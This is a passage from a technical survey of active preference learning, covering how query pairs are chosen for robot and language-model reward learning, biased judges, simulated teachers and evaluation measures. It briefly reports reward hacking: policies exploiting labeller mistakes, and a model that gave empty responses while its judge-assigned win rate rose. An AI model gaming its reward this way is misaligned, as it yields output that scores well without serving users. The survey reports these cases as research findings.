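$$v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v, \qquad v = \bar\Phi(\pi_0) - \bar\Phi(\pi_1)$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records the differences between the pairs it has already picked. The score is high when two policies differ in a direction that earlier pairs left unexplored. The agent runs each pair once, and people compare the resulting trajectories.

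The weak point is $\kappa$, whose square appears in the bound. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ equals $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that a person chooses the better of two trajectories whose returns differ as much as possible. It is about 5 if the largest possible difference in return is 1, and about 22,000 if that difference is 10. It grows because people nearly always choose an option that is overwhelmingly better, so their answers give little information about how much better it is. Zhan and colleagues avoid most of this growth by asking people to compare single actions, which usually differ less in value than whole trajectories do. But it is hard for people to make these comparisons, because they have to judge each action by what would follow if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards.

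In both theories, the agent gets every answer before it learns its policy, the approach that went wrong in Pong. Christiano and colleagues' early labels there covered only the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy, whereas the theories assume that exploration has covered everything a good policy might do. They also assume that a model of known complexity describes people's judgements. Neither assumption is realistic for a neural network that learns from images. PEBBLE borrows the idea of exploring first for its pre-training but keeps asking questions afterwards, which seems safer for most practical systems.

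### What is left for people to answer

For much of the human work in these experiments, labellers followed the researchers' instructions rather than their own preferences. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that the cheetah robot should move to the right as fast as possible, and that in Breakout the player should hit the ball and break the coloured blocks. The researchers had already said what they wanted in these instructions, and the contractors only had to apply them to thousands of clips.

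A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can supply the preferences. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Yufei Wang and colleagues gave such a model a short description of the task and pairs of images of the agent's behaviour, then trained the reward model on its choices between the images. When answers are this easy to get, choosing the questions carefully matters less because a developer can ask more of them.

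A reward model can still overrate behaviour when labels are easy to obtain. A labeller that mistakes a gripper in front of a cup for a gripper holding it will probably make the same mistake every time, so extra labels will not average it out, and the policy may well learn to exploit it. People therefore still need to check what the policy does when its predicted reward is high, as in ReQueST's reward-maximizing queries. A few such checks are likely to help more than the same number of labels on ordinary clips.

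People also have to supply whatever the instructions leave out. A vision-language model can probably detect whether the corridor robot reached the far end without touching anyone, but the images don't show how much room a particular person would like, so someone has to specify it.

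## Choosing which language-model responses people compare

For a language model, a prompt replaces the starting state, and a response replaces the trajectory. The model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every response it could write. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

Choosing which responses to compare is in some ways simpler than the robot case. One answer usually has no effect on which prompt comes next, so theorists tend to treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem. The system can also generate many candidate responses without needing a simulator or risking damage. The difficulty is the number of labels needed. Ji, He and Gu (2024) give the example of Zephyr-7B, an open model whose preference training used a dataset of 62,000 pairs, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*.

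### Prompts, pairs and annotators

The standard formal description is a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose values it doesn't know. In the dueling version, it chooses two options and finds out only which one won. "Contextual" means that the learner first sees information that affects the options' values, here the prompt $x$. The outcome of each comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model.

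The reward of a response $y$ is again a weighted sum of features, $r(x, y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x, y)$, but the features $\phi$ usually come from the language model's last layer, and nobody picks them by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 4,096 features for a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas Sadigh's driving reward had five.

Bandit algorithms are designed to keep regret low, which here means the total amount by which the chosen responses fall short of the best ones. This is useful for a system that learns from its users while serving them, but less useful for collecting data from annotators, because a bad response does them no harm when they only have to compare it with a better one.

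Many of the methods below use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. A response's implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the frozen copy, so the language model acts as its own reward model.

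The system has to choose the prompts, the two responses to each prompt, and sometimes the annotator. A common rule is to choose the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the model spreads its probability over many different responses. Entropy is a rough guide because it can be high even when the model responds well. A request for a poem, for example, has high entropy because it has thousands of good answers.

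### Spreading the questions out

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that works out which measurements will best pin down some unknown quantities. It measures what a comparison $q$ can reveal about the weights by its Fisher information,

$$I(q) = p(1-p)\, \Delta\phi\, \Delta\phi^\top$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that the first response wins and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the answer becomes more predictable. The rest of the formula records the direction in which the responses differ.

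D-optimal design, the most popular version, picks the questions whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. If $M$ is the matrix so far, one more question multiplies its determinant by

$$1 + p(1-p)\, \Delta\phi^\top M^{-1} \Delta\phi$$

This is nearly the same score that Zhan and colleagues used to pick pairs of policies, and it also favours differences that earlier questions did not cover.

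Fixed features don't account for DPO changing the whole model. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces $\phi$ with a gradient, which measures how a response's implied reward would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. These gradients contain a huge number of values, so the method computes them only for a small set of add-on weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 values. It also scales the gradients to equal magnitude, because short responses produce larger gradients and would otherwise be selected too often.

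In each round, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 pairs from the current model and labelled 50. On Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, the models they trained received higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs from two earlier active methods. However, the same reward model provided the labels and scored the results, so the experiment mainly shows that the method raises that reward model's scores with fewer labels.

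They also fine-tuned one small model on two sets of text and then trained both versions on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. Comparisons chosen for one model may therefore be less useful for its successor, which is a reason for a developer who replaces models often to choose comparisons at random.

Annotators can also judge a pair of responses by several standards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but each standard normally needs its own labels. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats every combination of pair and standard as a separate query and again scores each one using the model's own gradients. The method outperformed existing active methods at the same labelling cost.

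### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Ji and colleagues let the system decide for each prompt whether to ask at all. It picks one response at random and a second that, given what it knows so far, could beat the first by the most. It then computes

$$\sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top M^{-1} \Delta\phi}$$

and asks a person only if the result is above a threshold. Otherwise it moves on and leaves its estimate as it was.

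The number of questions is provably at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best response and a worse one on any prompt. The total regret is at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta$. Neither bound grows with the number of prompts, so the system eventually stops asking. With a threshold of zero, it would ask about every prompt. The bound on questions is useless for estimating actual label counts, since $d^2$ alone is about 17 million for 4,096 features.

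The practical version, ADPO, works with DPO. It collects a label when the model is unsure which response is better, and otherwise trains the model on its own prediction. On the Zephyr model, ADPO used about half as many labels as ordinary DPO and scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a set of standard benchmarks. Because ordinary DPO used all the labels, this comparison alone doesn't show that the chosen half was better than a random half would have been. Training on the model's own predictions can also reinforce its mistakes, because ADPO collects no label when the model is confidently wrong.

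### Close calls

A single difficult comparison determines $\Delta$ and so raises the bound for every other comparison. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) avoids this with an instance-dependent guarantee, which adapts to how hard each comparison in the data is. The goal is to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair.

Suppose the system estimates that response A beats B by 2, give or take 1.5, and that C beats D by 0.2, give or take 0.6. Selecting the pair with the widest range would have people compare A and B, even though that whole range already favors A. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty and selects the pair with the highest result. This gives $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ for A and B and $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ for C and D, so it selects C and D. Uncertainty sampling, the classic alternative,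 always selects the pair with the smallest estimated difference, even if the estimate is already precise enough to show which response wins.

Zhao and Jun's method can save many labels. Suppose there are $d$ pairs that each depend on a different feature, and the rewards differ by 1 in every pair except the last, where they differ by $\epsilon$. A method that chooses pairs only by their widths queries all of them equally often, so it needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

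Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model. Reward models trained on the comparisons it chose predicted held-out preferences better than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, the algorithm's advantage over D-optimal design was small. They did not train a language model on the results.

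It is also doubtful that pairs of nearly equal responses are worth so many labels. Finding the better of two responses whose rewards differ by $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, but choosing the wrong one lowers the reward by only $\epsilon$. Spending many labels on such pairs makes more sense for a reward model that must rank all responses correctly than for a language model that only has to give good ones.

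### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, do almost the reverse and look for lopsided pairs. They built preference datasets from about 60,000 prompts in an existing collection called UltraFeedback. For each batch of prompts, the system works as follows:

1. Thirty open-weight language models answer every prompt. They come from 12 families and range from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters.
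2. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model predicts the reward of each response. The spread of the predictions gives a range of plausible rewards.
3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty responses.
4. A judge says which of the two is better.
5. The ensemble retrains on the labels collected so far.

The rewards predicted by the ensemble's members could drift apart by a constant even while the members agree on every pair, and the system would wrongly count this drift as uncertainty. Training therefore keeps the predicted rewards centred on zero. It also keeps each network near its own random starting point so that the networks don't all converge on the same predictions too early.

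Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection rules. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from its plausible range and picks the highest, then draws again and picks the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose rewards could differ most within those ranges. They compare these rules with established bandit methods. Two of these are double Thompson sampling, which picks the highest in both draws and so tends to pair two good responses, and InfoMax, which picks the pair whose outcome is least certain.

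They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each dataset and measured its average gain on four benchmarks, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

| How the system picks a pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain of the language model | Gain of the reward model |
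|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all thirty | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large Qwen model over a small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs. The new rules also did well on three other sets of prompts and with two alternatives to DPO, although with those alternatives random pairs were much more competitive when the dataset was large.

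The judge, a language model called Qwen 3 235B, scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. Its preferences matched UltraFeedback's original ones 77% of the time, but those also came from a language model. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs came from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a language model as judge.

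The method in the last row of the table always pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It produced the best language model in the table, even though nobody judged the responses. Comparing such unequal responses provides little information, but the pair is still useful for DPO, which needs a good response to imitate and a clearly worse one to avoid. Much of the gain in this study therefore seems to come from choosing good training examples rather than asking informative questions.

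The labels did help. The Qwen pairs produced by far the worst reward model and fell behind when the researchers replaced DPO with other algorithms, probably because the pairs came from only two models. DRTS also did better than judging all thirty responses, though it needed judgements on only two. It still needs all thirty responses, about 1.8 million for the whole dataset, so it reduces labelling but not computing.

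### Random pairs from the model's own responses

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. It compares random pairs with active preference learning (APL), a method that William Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. APL first takes the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implied reward. The experiments used online DPO, in which the model in training writes new candidate responses at each step. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the labels came from three reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

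On the harmlessness task, the researchers tested three models with four judges and trained each combination with three random seeds. APL had the higher average win rate against the starting model in six of the twelve combinations, and random selection did in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection did better on all three models, with the largest gap on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model (85% against 66% for APL). One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection. APL did not save any labels. If it had, the specialist time saved would have justified the three minutes of computing.

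APL did seem to protect fragile models, which in some runs raised their win rate with a weak judge but lost their other abilities. One 2-billion-parameter Gemma model ended up giving only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. With that judge, Gemma models trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks, with huge variation between seeds, while the average with APL hardly changed. The effect was much smaller with stronger judges, so a better judge may be a cheaper remedy.

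### Why the two studies disagree

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the responses come from | Thirty models of very different sizes | The model in training |
| Choice of prompts | Every prompt gets one pair | Highest entropy first |
| Choice of pairs | Largest gap according to an ensemble trained on the labels | Largest gap in the model's own implied reward |
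| Random baseline | Two of the thirty models' responses | Two of the current model's responses |

Both methods look for large gaps, so that cannot explain the difference, but the response pool probably explains much of it. A selection rule can't find large gaps if the candidates are all about equally good. If response quality follows a bell curve, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst differ by 1.7 in a pool of three and 4.1 in a pool of thirty. The standard deviation must also be much larger when the responses come from models ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters than when one model writes them all.

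The random baselines also differ in strength. A random pair from thirty models may compare two responses that the model in training would never write, whereas random pairs in online DPO always come from that model's current behaviour. Hu and colleagues found comparisons of current behaviour most useful for simulated robots.

APL may be a poor selection rule. Lin and colleagues found it did worse than random selection on Llama-2, and they suggest that later in training it picks pairs the model already ranks correctly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used APL to choose which of a language model's predictions of people's preferences to replace with true answers. Replacing a fifth of the predictions this way raised label accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while replacing a random fifth raised it by 3.7 points.

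The two studies mostly agree on the older methods. InfoMax and double Thompson sampling both produced worse language models than random pairs did, even with thirty models to choose from. ActiveDPO is the best evidence that choosing pairs can help with a model's own responses, but its measure of success was average reward, which can rise while a model's responses get much worse, as the empty responses show. Running DRTS and APL on both kinds of response pool would separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the selection rule. It is also unclear whether either result would hold for much larger models. Oh and colleagues leave this open, and Lin and colleagues observe that selection methods tend to perform more alike as models grow.

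### When the judge is biased

When a language model is the judge, its biases can distort the results more under active selection than under random selection. For example, a judge might favour long answers. In a random sample, the longer answer may be better about half the time, so the bias roughly cancels out. An active method changes the mix of pairs, so the bias may no longer cancel out.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the judge's bias when choosing pairs. The method uses some trusted human labels to estimate people's preferences and the judge's bias together, and counts only information that helps distinguish the two. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9 across the chosen pairs, the judge's labels contain only $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ as much information about how much people value accuracy as they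 appear to. The method therefore prioritizes pairs in which accuracy and length vary separately. It also gives more weight to preferences that would change the policy.

On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers, this method reduced regret by an average of 29.1% compared with a similar design that ignored the bias. The test covered 17 judges, but the policies were calculated from the estimated rewards instead of by training language models. The method needs past data in which people and the judge labelled the same kinds of pairs. If it estimates the bias poorly, it can do worse than the design that ignores the bias.

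### Choosing who answers

When people give the labels, the system can choose among them too. The usual approach gives each annotator $j$ a rationality coefficient $\beta_j$ and scores every combination of question and annotator. The Fisher information of an answer is then

$$\beta_j^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\, \Delta\phi\, \Delta\phi^\top$$

where $p_j$ is the chance that this annotator picks the first response. For two equally good responses, an annotator with a coefficient of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a coefficient of 1. But if the rewards differ by 3, the less reliable annotator provides over four times as much, because the other almost always gives the same answer. The best person to ask therefore depends on the question.

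An annotator's reliability can also depend on the topic, though many methods assume it doesn't. Liu and colleagues' method accounts for this variation and uses D-optimal design to choose prompts and annotators together. A weakness of all these models is that they treat disagreement as error. If most annotators like long answers and one likes short ones, that person looks unreliable, and the system may stop asking them.

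Ding and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that people really do want different things. In their setting, a language model guesses each person's preferences from a profile, and the developer can afford to replace only some of the guesses with real answers. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is approximately proportional to

$$s_{ij}\; w_i\; (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the expected squared error of the guess, which the method estimates with three other language models. The weight $w_i$ lets the developer favour a particular group. $U_i$ measures how accurate person $i$'s labels are so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\rho$ sets how much priority goes to people whose labels are poor. At $\rho = 1$ these people get no priority. At $\rho = -5$, someone with $U_i = 0.6$ counts about four times as much as someone with $U_i = 0.9$.

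The researchers replaced 20% of the guesses in four collections of synthetic preferences. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people improved the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 percentage points, but that group took more than a third of the budget and the worst-served people did worse. Keeping the doubled weights but setting $\rho$ to −5 reduced the group's gain to about 4 points, and the average accuracy over everyone was only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than with equal weights.

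They then trained language models on the mixed labels. With the group favoured and $\rho = -5$, the models recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap in prediction accuracy between training on guesses alone and training on true labels alone. The best competing method recovered 50% to 59%. Because the gap was small, the advantage was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In a small test, 13 people ranked the models' responses by how well they suited a given persona. They placed the new method's responses above those from random selection and about level with those from training on all the true labels.

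The choice of whom to favour affected the trained models much less than it affected the labels. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings of the weights, each measure of accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points. The method also helped with personas it had never asked about, which suggests that one person's answers improve the model's predictions for others. That would explain why it mattered so little who got the extra questions.

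## How the methods are tested

Ding and colleagues' results show that a method for choosing questions can look useful or useless depending on what researchers measure. Results also depend on who or what answers the questions, and in most of the experiments so far, a program answered them.

### What researchers measure

| Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of learned and true reward | The true reward function | Counts errors that never affect behaviour |
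| Accuracy on held-out choices | Answers the system has not learned from | Depends on which pairs are in the test |
| Regret of the policy | The true reward function and a trained policy | Mixes faults in the reward model with faults in the training |
| Number of queries | A target to reach | Depends on the target |
| Human minutes | Real people | Varies from person to person |
| Computing time | Similar hardware for every method | Dates quickly |
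| Satisfaction | Real people | Can reflect the experience of answering as well as the result |

Sadigh and colleagues measured how close the learned weights were to the true weights by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine below 1 need not matter, because slightly wrong weights can still lead to the best trajectory. Wilde and colleagues therefore also reported relative reward, which compares the trajectory the robot would choose with the best one available. This measure is closer to what users care about, but it covers only the scenarios in which the researchers computed trajectories.

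EPIC distance works for rewards of any form and doesn't require a trained policy. Its weakness, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, is that it needs rewards for transitions that may be impossible. Two reward functions for the corridor robot could count as different only because they assign different rewards to driving through a wall.

Testing a model on held-out choices doesn't require knowing the true reward, so researchers can do it with real people. They often report the log-likelihood of those choices, which takes the model's confidence into account. If the person answers "A", a model that gave "A" a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 and one that gave it 0.6 scores −0.51, although both predicted the right answer. If the person answers "B", the scores are −2.30 and −0.92, so the more confident model does worse.

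The difficulty of the test pairs can greatly change the result. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) simulated users of assistive robots, such as exoskeletons, who compared each new setting with the previous one. The method needed 413 queries to predict 90% of choices correctly on a test balanced between close and clear-cut pairs. It needed about 50 when the test left out the closest pairs.

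The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort, because harder questions take longer to answer. If a random question takes four seconds and an actively chosen one takes six, needing a third fewer questions saves no time. When people compare exoskeleton settings, they have to walk in each one, so thinking time hardly matters. At two minutes per query, Park and Collins's method would save 18 hours compared with random queries.

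Choosing questions also takes computing time. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, choosing 60 questions by information gain added about two minutes to the running time of PreferenceEKF but three and a half hours to that of the slow sampling method.

User studies can measure whether people like the resulting behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a related check that compares a person's preferences over distributions of trajectories with those a reward function implies. This check is only as reliable as the preferences people state.

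### A more accurate reward model can give a worse policy

Most definitions of regret, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, compare a policy with the best possible one. Normalised regret also takes the worst into account:

$$\frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under the true reward, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest expected returns any policy can get. The result is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

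Suppose the corridor robot can pass a person in four ways, and its policy always takes the one with the highest learned return.

| Way of passing | True return | Learned return after 20 answers | Learned return after 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and slow | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wide and fast | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Close and slow | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Close and fast | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
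| Normalised regret | | 0 | 0.25 |

After 20 answers, the reward model gets half the pairs wrong, but the robot still picks the best way to pass. After 40, the model gets only one pair wrong, but that pair contains the two best options, so the robot picks the second best.

Fluri et al. (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved a more general result. A low enough expected error on test data guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. This is mainly because training the policy changes which behaviour occurs. Suppose the robot also brushes past the person in one of every 1,000 recorded trajectories. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs would include this behaviour. A reward model could get all of those pairs wrong and still be 99.8% accurate, yet a policy trained on it could brush past people every time.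 Similar problems remain when training limits how far the policy can change, as RLHF often does.

Regret is hard to interpret because a policy may do badly either because the reward model is wrong or because the reinforcement learning failed. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures used in human–robot interaction and found that most fell into two classes, both of which could fail to indicate how good the learned behaviour was.

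Park and Collins's results show why it helps to report several measures. Their method needed fewer queries than information gain, but both produced about equally good final policies. Their method did better when they reused the learned models under 210 new sets of limits on the robot's controls. A more accurate reward model may therefore be worth the effort if the robot or its surroundings will change.

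### Programs that answer like people

Comparing algorithms can take hundreds of training runs, far more than people could answer questions for. A simulated teacher answers instantly, and its known reward function lets researchers calculate exactly how well the policy does. But early tests in deep reinforcement learning mostly used perfect teachers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less reliable ones. Their program answers a query as follows:

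1. If both segments have a return below some threshold, it skips the question.
2. If the returns differ by less than another threshold, it answers "equal".
3. Otherwise, it chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the weighted return $\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the segment. Values of $\gamma$ below 1 make the early steps count less.
4. With probability $\varepsilon$, it reverses its choice.

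Lee and colleagues tested the methods with a perfect teacher and five others, each differing from it in one way. The noisy teacher has a rationality coefficient of 1, and the mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers. The short-sighted teacher discounts earlier steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight. Of the other two, one skips some questions and the other declares some ties. Their thresholds are 10% of the current policy's average return over a segment, so they rise as the agent improves.

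The researchers used these teachers to compare PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with those that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. PEBBLE did better in most environments, so wrong answers mainly lowered the scores and did not generally change which method did better. On the four-legged walking task, teachers that skipped questions or declared ties led to better results than the perfect teacher, perhaps because a perfect teacher has to name a winner even when two segments are almost the same.

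Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries for PEBBLE on the four-legged task. Ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy again did best. Choosing pairs to cover as many different states as possible was slower than random selection and performed no better. When the teacher could declare ties, the two best methods produced more of them than the others did, so ties are not necessarily useless answers.

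Other design choices mattered less. Asking more questions early or late was not much better than spreading them evenly. Training the reward model to give each label a probability of 95% instead of 100% hardly helped with the teacher that made mistakes.

The benchmark let researchers compare methods under the same errors, and later work such as *RIME* (2024), a method for noisy preferences, reuses its simulated teachers. But a method can do well on the whole benchmark and still fail with people who get tired, favour the clip on the left or change their minds about what they want, because none of the teachers simulates these behaviours.

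#### APReL

B-Pref standardises tasks and teachers. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) provides a Python library of interchangeable parts for the learning methods. The library works with any simulation that uses the common OpenAI Gym interface, if the researcher supplies a function that turns trajectories into features. The researcher picks a type of question, a model of how people answer, a way to store the belief and an acquisition function. The library can also start from demonstrations, choose questions in batches and compare the learned model with the person's answers.

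The acquisition functions include volume removal, information gain, maximum regret and Thompson sampling. Another, by Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, selects two reward functions that are both likely but disagree strongly, and the person compares the best trajectory under each. A researcher can swap one acquisition function for another and leave everything else unchanged, so a difference in results is easier to explain.

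The version of the library described in 2021 required the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and chose trajectories from a fixed set. That suits the driving and tossing experiments better than systems like PEBBLE, where the candidates change as the policy learns.

### Chosen questions against random ones

Christiano and colleagues tested their method by removing one component at a time, a procedure called ablation. A simulated teacher gave 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. One version kept the ensemble but drew its queries at random, and it did better than the full method on some tasks. A later system by Borja Ibarz and colleagues left out active selection.

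Christiano and colleagues found that actively selecting queries hurt performance on some tasks. They blamed their rough measure of uncertainty but did not test that explanation. Clarke's Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), tested seven possible explanations. Most of its experiments used CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A simulated teacher supplied the labels, and the main measure was how many the agent needed to solve the task.

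| Possible reason for the lack of benefit | Result |
|---|---|
| The reward model kept training on old labels instead of starting afresh | Starting afresh helped random and chosen queries alike |
| The batches were too large | Choosing one query at a time needed fewer labels than choosing ten |
| The acquisition function was wrong | None of four did significantly better than random selection |
| An ensemble was the wrong way to estimate uncertainty | Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, did no better |
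| The uncertainty estimates were poor | They were good enough to avoid repeated questions |
| The task was too easy | Choosing brought no benefit on two easy tasks |
| Informative behaviour was too rare | Choosing helped on a harder task, where such behaviour was uncommon but not too rare |

Clarke tested the uncertainty estimates by taking 50 candidate pairs and adding 50 copies of one of them. Random selection wasted many labels on the copies, while selection by information gain did about as well as before. This made it less likely that a bug in the code explained the disappointing results.

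The agent could solve CartPole with about 30 labels. Clarke cites image classification work in which active learning did no better than random selection for about the first 50 labels, because the uncertainty estimates were still poor. An agent can therefore solve an easy task before its uncertainty estimates are good enough for active learning to help.

Clarke then used a grid of 16 squares in which the agent had to reach a goal. An agent moving at random reached the goal in 17% of its clips, and choosing queries actively did not help, although this test had only one run. A harder version added a square of lava next to the goal, and about 1% of clips had a positive return, 4% had a negative return and the rest had a return of zero. Over three runs of this version, selecting queries by information gain or ensemble disagreement required fewer labels than selecting them at random.

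Suppose one clip in 100 shows a success, and the system draws 50 candidate pairs and asks about five of them. The 100 clips include at least one success 63% of the time, so there is often one for a good acquisition function to select. Five pairs chosen at random would include one only about 10% of the time. If successes occur once in 100,000 clips, the candidates almost never include one, and no acquisition function can help.

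Clarke concluded that choosing queries helps when the reward takes many labels to learn and informative behaviour is uncommon but still appears in the candidate pool. This fits the PEBBLE experiments, where selection helped on the four-legged task but not on two simpler ones. However, Clarke's evidence for the benefit is weak because it comes from three runs on a tiny grid.

#### Later results

Zhou and Biyik (2026) ran much larger tests, with 12 tasks and 12 runs per task. They compared information gain with random selection for five ways of storing the belief, and measured the average log-likelihood of predictions over the course of learning.

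| How the system stores its belief | Gain from choosing | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Slow sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Actively choosing questions can help, but the benefit ranges from large to none on the same tasks, and it depends on the acquisition function. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or predictive entropy, actively choosing questions no longer helped either of the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling.

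Park and Collins found a clearer saving. To reach 10% error, their system needed 958 queries chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by their own method. But as the number of outcomes that mattered to the user grew, information gain lost its advantage and eventually needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins suspect that it picked queries because of disagreements in parts of the space where the system had little data and was only extrapolating. So even when a reward takes many labels to learn, choosing queries is not always worthwhile.

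Park and Collins's method scores a question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about other settings near the point where the user's preference switches. It also accounts for uncertainty about how a setting will affect the user's body. The method kept its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, but they have not yet tested it on people.

### Reasons to doubt a good result

Many simulated teachers answer according to the same model that the learner assumes. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that Wilson and colleagues had drawn their simulated answers from their own Bayesian model. Using the same model probably favours active methods over random questioning, because active methods use it to choose questions as well as to learn from the answers. If the model is wrong, an active system may keep choosing questions that people can't answer reliably.

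Some tests use simulated people who don't match the learner's assumptions. Park and Collins generated users' rewards and physical responses in four ways, only one of which matched their model. After 1,000 queries, the error was between 6.4% and 7.7% for all four. But it rose sharply when the learner had no data on an outcome that the user cared about. Including irrelevant outcomes did much less harm. With real users, the designer may not know which outcomes matter, so leaving one out is a serious risk.

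Tuning can also make a comparison unfair. If researchers tune only their new method, they may mistake the improvement from tuning for a benefit of choosing queries. When Clarke improved the reinforcement learning algorithm's settings partway through the project, both random and chosen queries needed fewer labels. Reported totals also rarely include the labels used for tuning. Trying 20 settings with 700 labels each takes 14,000 labels, which a program can easily provide but most users could not.

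Reinforcement learning results vary so much between training runs that averages over a few runs are unreliable. Clarke needed 40 runs per method to get reasonably steady averages on CartPole. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs for their simulated-teacher curves. With five runs per method, the difference between two averages has to be about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.45 for 40 runs.

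Small user studies have the same problem. If ten people each choose between two robots, at least nine have to prefer the same one for the result to be statistically significant. Such studies can detect a large advantage, but they provide little evidence about whether a method works equally well for different kinds of people.

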